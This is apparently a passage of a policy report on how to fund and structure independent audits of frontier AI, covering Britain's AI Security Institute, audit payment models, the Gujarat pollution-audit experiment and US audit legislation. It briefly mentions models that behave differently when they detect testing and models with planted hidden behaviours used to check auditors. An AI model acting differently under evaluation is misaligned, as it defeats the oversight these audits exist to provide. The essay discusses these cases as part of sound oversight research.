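But cooperation doesn't help when a company chooses not to fix a problem. Westminster Brief records a Commons exchange in May in which the MP Anneliese Dodds said AISI's testing hadn't stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Enforcement is a reasonable answer for images, which people can see and report, but it helps less with a dangerous ability that nobody outside the company has seen.

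The government's plans have since gone back and forth. In October, *UK government plans to make frontier AI companies report safety risks and accept monitoring* (2026), a brief Chinese-language report from Jiemian News, described preparations for compulsory safety reports. In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

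The EU will be a useful test of that fear, because its law already gives the Commission the power to evaluate models. If American companies keep selling their best models there after the Commission has used that power, Reynolds' argument will look much weaker. Companies might still find it easier to leave Britain, which is a smaller market.

### Who sets the agenda

The government also decides which risks AISI studies. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime (ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025)). The government said at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone who suspects that a hiring tool discriminates therefore gets little help from the country's largest public testing body.

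AISI continued to work on other dangers after it was renamed. In a letter to Parliament that year, DSIT wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals who misuse them. AISI still studies whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Britain has had three prime ministers since the institute opened, and by September 2026 the AI minister had moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office and a new business department. The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, has given AISI a more public role. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter about the growing risks on the same day he discussed them with the Liaison Committee, a parliamentary committee that questions prime ministers. AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards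 before the next G20 meeting. This attention probably helped it win more money, but an institute that times its publications around the prime minister's schedule could find it hard to publish something the prime minister doesn't want to hear.

Some influence by ministers is proper, because voters can remove ministers but not METR's donors. Public bodies can also impose strict rules on conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining AISI, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value.

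But voters need information to hold ministers to account, and AISI mainly serves the government. In April, Narayan described its role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament). Even members of Parliament have had trouble reaching it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that a meeting with AISI it needed for an inquiry into AI and work was still unconfirmed almost two months after it asked. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan that month with questions about the Hugging Face break-in (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

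### Grants and computing for outsiders

A public body could more directly expand who can contest AI systems by paying outsiders to run their own tests. AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 (about $267,000) per project from a total of £5 million (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*), enough for 25 full grants. The fund is open to researchers who study threats such as misuse of AI or the failure of critical systems, so a group testing a benefits algorithm for bias would probably not qualify.

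The table compares one full grant with the prices of some serious evaluations.

| Evaluation | Price | What one grant would cover |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, one pass with o1 | $9,500 | 28 passes |
| 30,000 runs with GPT-6 Astra, to check for leaked card numbers | $187,000 | All of it |
| The same test with Claude Fable 5.1 | $391,000 | About two thirds |
| Brundage and colleagues' most limited audit of a frontier company | $300,000–600,000 | 45–89% |
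| METR's two-month investigation | Over $10 million | Less than 3% |

The first three prices do not include wages. At METR's rate, a full grant pays one expert for less than 11 months, with nothing left for tokens. University researchers cost less, and many already have salaries, so the grant is most useful to them. A grant of this size could support a good study of one well-defined claim about a commercial agent, but not an inquiry into how a developer trained it.

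Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to become a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff. They would rather it supported private assurance firms, for example by maintaining its free Inspect software and setting requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met those requirements. This would help testing businesses grow, but it would do less for a challenger that has no customers and needs funding more than certification.

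Governments also give researchers time on public supercomputers. Britain's AI Research Resource is a network of these machines, and the 2025 Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of its capacity (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*). One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 high-end Nvidia chips. In about 40 minutes, it could in principle supply the 3,700 processor hours that Goyal and colleagues used for their audit experiment. The obstacle for a study of that size is therefore getting an allocation, not a lack of capacity. A university researcher with a formal proposal is better placed to get one than a journalist or a tenants' group.

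The United States started a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, in January 2024. It gave researchers and teachers at American institutions time on public supercomputers, along with resources donated by companies. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits, partly for research on safety and evaluation.

Donated credits matter because outsiders can't run a closed model on a public supercomputer. They can use public processors to study a model with public weights, but to test GPT-6 Astra, they have to pay OpenAI or ask it for credits. Public computing therefore makes it cheaper to challenge the companies that already release the most, but does little to help outsiders challenge those that keep their models closed.

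Governments can get credits on a very large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million of them to a new British laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, in which the government is investing £100 million. If independent testers received 1% of those credits, they could pay for about 14 of the 30,000-run tests on GPT-6 Astra. But the developers would still be the donors, and could object to paying for tests designed to embarrass them. Such a large gift also gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies whose models AISI tests.

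### Joint testing and countries with no institute

Institutes can save money by testing together. If ten countries each spent $1 million on similar private test environments, they would together spend as much as CAISI's annual budget. Sharing one environment would save most of that, although each extra user increases the risk of a leak, and every country's tests would miss the same problems.

The international network of institutes has published results from three joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model with public weights. The second, led by Singapore, compared safeguards in ten languages, again using models that anyone could download. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents and included new tasks from Kenya's institute.

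The main benefit so far has been better methods. An agent's score can depend on details such as how many attempts it gets or which model marks its work, so institutes have to agree on these before they can compare results. Testing in more languages also exposed weaknesses in automated marking that English-only tests would have missed.

There is less evidence that joint testing helps anyone contest a particular company's claims. The first two exercises used models with public weights, which was practical because no developer had to give permission, but they therefore show little about whether a group of governments could get access to a closed model. With the developers' agreement, the American and British institutes did jointly test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published reports on both. The work was also divided unequally, since Kenya wrote tasks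 for the third exercise but Singapore and Britain supplied the scoring tools.

Most countries have no institute. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments, which would cost them far less than building their own. A country that accepted would depend on Britain's priorities, and also on Washington's, since the White House asked in September to see new models before America's international partners did. If the country's main concern was fraud in its own languages, it would still need local people to write the tests.

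## Ways to fund auditors without letting the audited company choose them

Countries without a public testing body will have to rely mostly on private auditors. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. This is simple and costs the government nothing, but it gives auditors a reason to please their clients.

### How auditee-pays bends findings

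Let *L* be the future profit an auditor loses by writing an honest but unwelcome report, *d* the chance that someone catches a false report, and *S* what the auditor loses if caught. A purely self-interested auditor will write the false report if

*L* > *d* × *S*

If honesty would cost the auditor $500,000 in future profit and getting caught would cost $5 million, cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 10%.

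Most auditors probably don't calculate like this. But Brundage and colleagues, who discuss payment models in an appendix to their January 2026 paper, expect that competing for a client's business can also bias auditors unconsciously. They cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example.

Credit ratings offer some evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

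Having the audited company pay also rewards cheap work. A company that only wants a certificate has no reason to pay for a thorough audit, so careful auditors lose business. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a technology auditor calls for rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting firms that do the job properly. Desai, who runs Schellman, a seller of accredited AI assurance, asks who will audit the AI auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Strict entry rules could also protect established firms like theirs from new competitors.

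### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table compares them with having the audited company pay the auditor. The last two columns show the most likely arrangement, though a law or contract could change it.

| Model | Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
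| Auditee-pays | The audited company | The audited company | The company, and others if the contract allows |
| Levy | Every company the law covers | The body that runs the levy | That body, and the public if the law requires it |
| Fee pool with neutral assignment | The companies in the pool | A neutral body | The neutral body and the company |
| Insurer-funded audit | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer | The insurer and the company |
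| Payment by business users | Companies that rely on the model | Those companies | Those companies |
| Direct state funding | Taxpayers | The government | The government, which decides what to publish |

Paying for an audit and choosing the auditor are separate powers. Anthropic chose METR, for example, even though METR takes no money from it. If a levy funded audits but each company still picked its own auditor, the conflict of interest would be almost unchanged.

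A levy can raise a lot from a large industry at a low rate. If the companies that a law covers had $50 billion of revenue between them, a levy of 0.01% would raise $5 million a year. That would pay for 8 to 16 of the most limited audits on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but only half of one $10 million inquiry into a serious incident. Six audits at the next level, at $1 million each, plus one such inquiry would cost $16 million, or 0.032% of revenue. A company with $10 billion of revenue would pay $3.2 million of that. Companies could easily afford this, though persuading legislators to impose the levy would be harder. Because the levy is a share of revenue, it wouldn't hurt small companies the way a fixed compliance bill does.

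Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would pay for the resulting accidents. Brundage and colleagues think relying on insurers deserves particular attention. Two of them work at the AI Underwriting Company, which may have a financial interest in it.

However, an insurer cares only about losses it has to cover. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million and an accident could cause $10 billion of harm. An audit that cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1% saves the public $100 million on average but saves the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer wouldn't pay more than $1 million for it. Some insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to audit those risks.

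Direct state funding frees auditors from their clients but ties them to ministers' priorities, as AISI's change of name showed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high potential for pollution needed a yearly audit from a private firm that they hired and paid themselves. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

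The system already had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, less than it usually cost to collect and analyse the samples. Auditors apparently often did not take all the readings they reported.

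Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants for two years. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The change had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a fund the researchers had raised, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
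3. **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also re-checked some of the other plants without telling the auditors beforehand. In this group, 29% of the audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false passes by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors under the new system also reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than those under the old system.

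Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their customer, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

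Because Duflo and colleagues tested all four parts together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor and re-checks alone wouldn't stop auditors from seeking a reputation for leniency. In the formula, random assignment reduced *L* and re-checks raised *d*. The old system had relied mainly on *S*, the threat of a ban, which did little because auditors rarely got caught.

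### What carries over to AI

A second technician with the same equipment can check a pollution reading, but answers to most of the important questions about frontier AI can't be checked this way. If a second team had estimated the speed-up in Anthropic's research at 1.4 times instead of METR's two, nobody could have told which estimate was more accurate or justified paying METR less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that people don't even agree on what the key risks are.

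| Condition | Gujarat | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer to compare with | Yes, a measured concentration and a legal limit | For error rates and fairness gaps, mostly yes; for a model's intentions, no |
| Cheap re-checks | Yes, a short repeat visit | For small tests, yes; for a $10 million inquiry, no |
| Many auditors and clients | 34 to 42 audit firms and 473 plants | A handful of frontier developers and specialised evaluators |
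| A duty to have an audit | Yes, though about 30% of plants filed none | In some places |
| A regulator that punishes bad results | Yes, up to cutting off a plant's electricity | In the EU, fines; in the United States, no general federal equivalent |

Re-checks work less well when there are few companies to audit. A Gujarat team that audited its maximum of 15 plants made 45 visits a year, so it could expect about nine re-checks. At the same rate, an AI auditor with one frontier client and one audit a year would face a re-check once every five years. Re-checking a fifth of the tests within each audit would work better, if the developer keeps the exact version of the model the auditor tested.

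Random assignment is also harder when only two or three organisations can judge a biological risk. A neutral body could still choose the auditor, but it would often have few candidates.

When an audit question has no known answer, a regulator could sometimes set up a test case whose answer it knows. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could give auditors models with a planted behaviour, like those that Sheshadri and colleagues trained, without telling them what to look for. But even the best tools in that study often failed, so a careful auditor could miss the behaviour, and a regulator would need many such trials to tell good auditors from bad ones.

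The experiment therefore supports neutral assignment and central payment most strongly for claims that someone can check by measuring again, such as a hiring tool's fairness gap or an agent's error rate. Removing *L* still seems sensible for an inquiry into why a model misbehaved, but we have no comparable evidence of how much it would help.

### What to reward

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how paying auditors for every problem they find can fail to make them try harder.

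In the model, 50 auditors each decide whether to invest in good tools. Only good auditors can catch unsafe companies, and the government can't tell which auditors are good. Fifty AI companies see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to develop AI safely. Companies and auditors copy successful strategies.

If the government pays auditors only for catching unsafe behaviour, good auditors earn no reward for their investment, because the companies they audit behave safely. Over time, auditors stop investing and companies go back to taking risks. A flat payment to every auditor doesn't help either, because poor auditors get it too.

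Bova recommends paying auditors every time unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a good audit costs *k* more than a superficial one, the reward is *g*, and the government discovers a missed problem with probability *d*. A good auditor keeps *g* − *k*. A poor auditor whose client is unsafe gets (1 − *d*) × *g* on average. Investing pays if

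*d* × *g* > *k*

If a good audit costs $200,000 more than a poor one and the government discovers half of what auditors miss, the reward has to be above $400,000. If the government discovers only a tenth, the reward has to be above $2 million. Governments therefore need enough expertise of their own to notice bad work, so they can't hand everything to private auditors.

This is a model, and some of its assumptions suit AI poorly. When Bova modeled an AI market concentrated in about ten companies, rewarding auditors helped less, and the real frontier market is at least that concentrated. More auditing can also slow down companies whose products carry little risk. But the recommendation fits what happened in Gujarat, where auditors could earn a bonus for accurate readings whether the plant was clean or dirty.

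### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The most direct attempt to apply neutral assignment to AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply certify their own products. They want private auditors to do the work because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. In outline, their plan has four steps:

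1. The federal government sets up the clearinghouse and uses it to oversee auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum standards.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and make it easier for new firms to enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit, so the company doesn't choose.

Neutral assignment would reduce *L*, and the threat of losing accreditation would raise *S*. To raise *d* as well, the clearinghouse could order re-checks.

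The plan's weak point is its opt-in fee. If six companies each paid $2 million a year into the pool and one left after a harsh audit, the pool would lose a sixth of its income and the company would escape further audits. The clearinghouse would therefore have some of the same reasons to keep companies happy as a single auditor does, although losing one client would hurt it much less. A compulsory levy would remove this problem. The clearinghouse would also need protection from the political influence that the proposal warns about in federal agencies, since the government would oversee it too.

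Companies will join a voluntary scheme only if they gain something. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a related plan in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in get a trusted signal of safety and "legal clarity". If legal clarity means protection from lawsuits, people harmed by an approved system could find it harder to get compensation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

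If companies can pick their verifier, verifiers could compete on price and leniency, as auditors did in Gujarat's old market. Licensing wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because Gujarat's auditors had licences too.

Another proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision and gets most of its money from the industry. According to the Cato Institute (2026), AI companies and lawmakers support the idea. FINRA and its predecessors relied on the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel members who broke them. A similar body for AI would settle who pays for audits, but the industry would have a large say in who conducts them.

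### Where American law stands

American politicians increasingly agree that outsiders should check frontier AI, but most measures so far do little to change who picks the auditor.

| Measure | What it does | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies promise to hire an external auditor | Deadline of December 31, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Requires audits of large developers twice a year | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
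| Senate negotiators' draft | Creates a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an independent audit every year | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set up a process for writing standards and a register of auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | Law |

The White House accord, which Duball describes as a self-regulatory plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, has the nearest deadline. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

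In Congress, the House draft would go further. Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026) describes it as the first federal requirement of its kind. States would license the auditors, who would check companies' transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Airia, which has a commercial interest in the subject, notes that the draft leaves most audit details undefined.

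The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked senators to require independent audits and let states keep stronger rules. Less than two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators might not introduce a bill before the November election. A Republican objection then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

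Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was criticized in the accounting press. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls it a meaningful step but wants companies to keep records as events happen and auditors to be truly independent. Because AI auditors lack correct values to check results against, such records would help by letting a second auditor at least check what the first one saw.

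The states have done more. California's AB 1405 will stop unregistered firms from offering AI audits, and under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for verifiers. Virginia's study could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these measures. California also asked a group of experts whether to require embedded evaluators and how to define an adequate audit (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

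Standards and registers should keep out the worst auditors, but a register only limits which auditors a company can choose. Illinois developers still hire their own auditors, as do the companies that signed the accord.

### Who can call for an audit

Even a well-funded, neutral pool may not help a journalist, a patient group or a rejected job applicant. If only regulators and companies can use it, other challengers still have to pay for their own tests and have no inside access to the developer.

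Brundage and colleagues discuss using criteria such as computing power, revenue, spending or model capability to decide which companies need an audit. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. These triggers are useful, but they don't let outsiders start an audit. An early draft of AB 1405 in the California Legislature let any person report misconduct by a registered auditor, but that right didn't extend to requesting an audit of an AI system.

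Workplace safety law has a stronger version. American employees who believe that a violation threatens them with physical harm can ask the federal safety agency for an inspection, and the agency must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds. The employees don't have to pay for the inspection or prove the violation first.

An audit pool could work similarly. If it reserved a fifth of the $5 million levy, or $1 million a year, for requests from the public, it could pay for 18 of the $55,000 tests for leaked card numbers each year. A challenger could do the 300-run trial for $550, and if the agent leaked a number, the pool would pay for the full test. People who can't afford even the trial could submit records of what happened to them, and several similar complaints could count as reasonable grounds.

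The pool would need someone to screen requests, because companies might use them to burden competitors and campaigners might send hundreds. Screening 500 requests for four hours each, at $150 an hour, would cost $300,000, nearly a third of the reserved money. A short form and a clear standard of evidence would reduce that cost. The pool could also make large companies pay for audits they request of their rivals.

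This right would help most when the evidence is inside the company. If a challenger suspects that a developer doctors its answers to testers, an auditor with legal access could examine the model's internals and report back, while buying more queries wouldn't settle the question. The challenger wouldn't need to see the company's secrets. But the law would have to guarantee an answer to the challenger's question, or the audit could go unpublished, as the audit of the child-welfare system in Latin America did.
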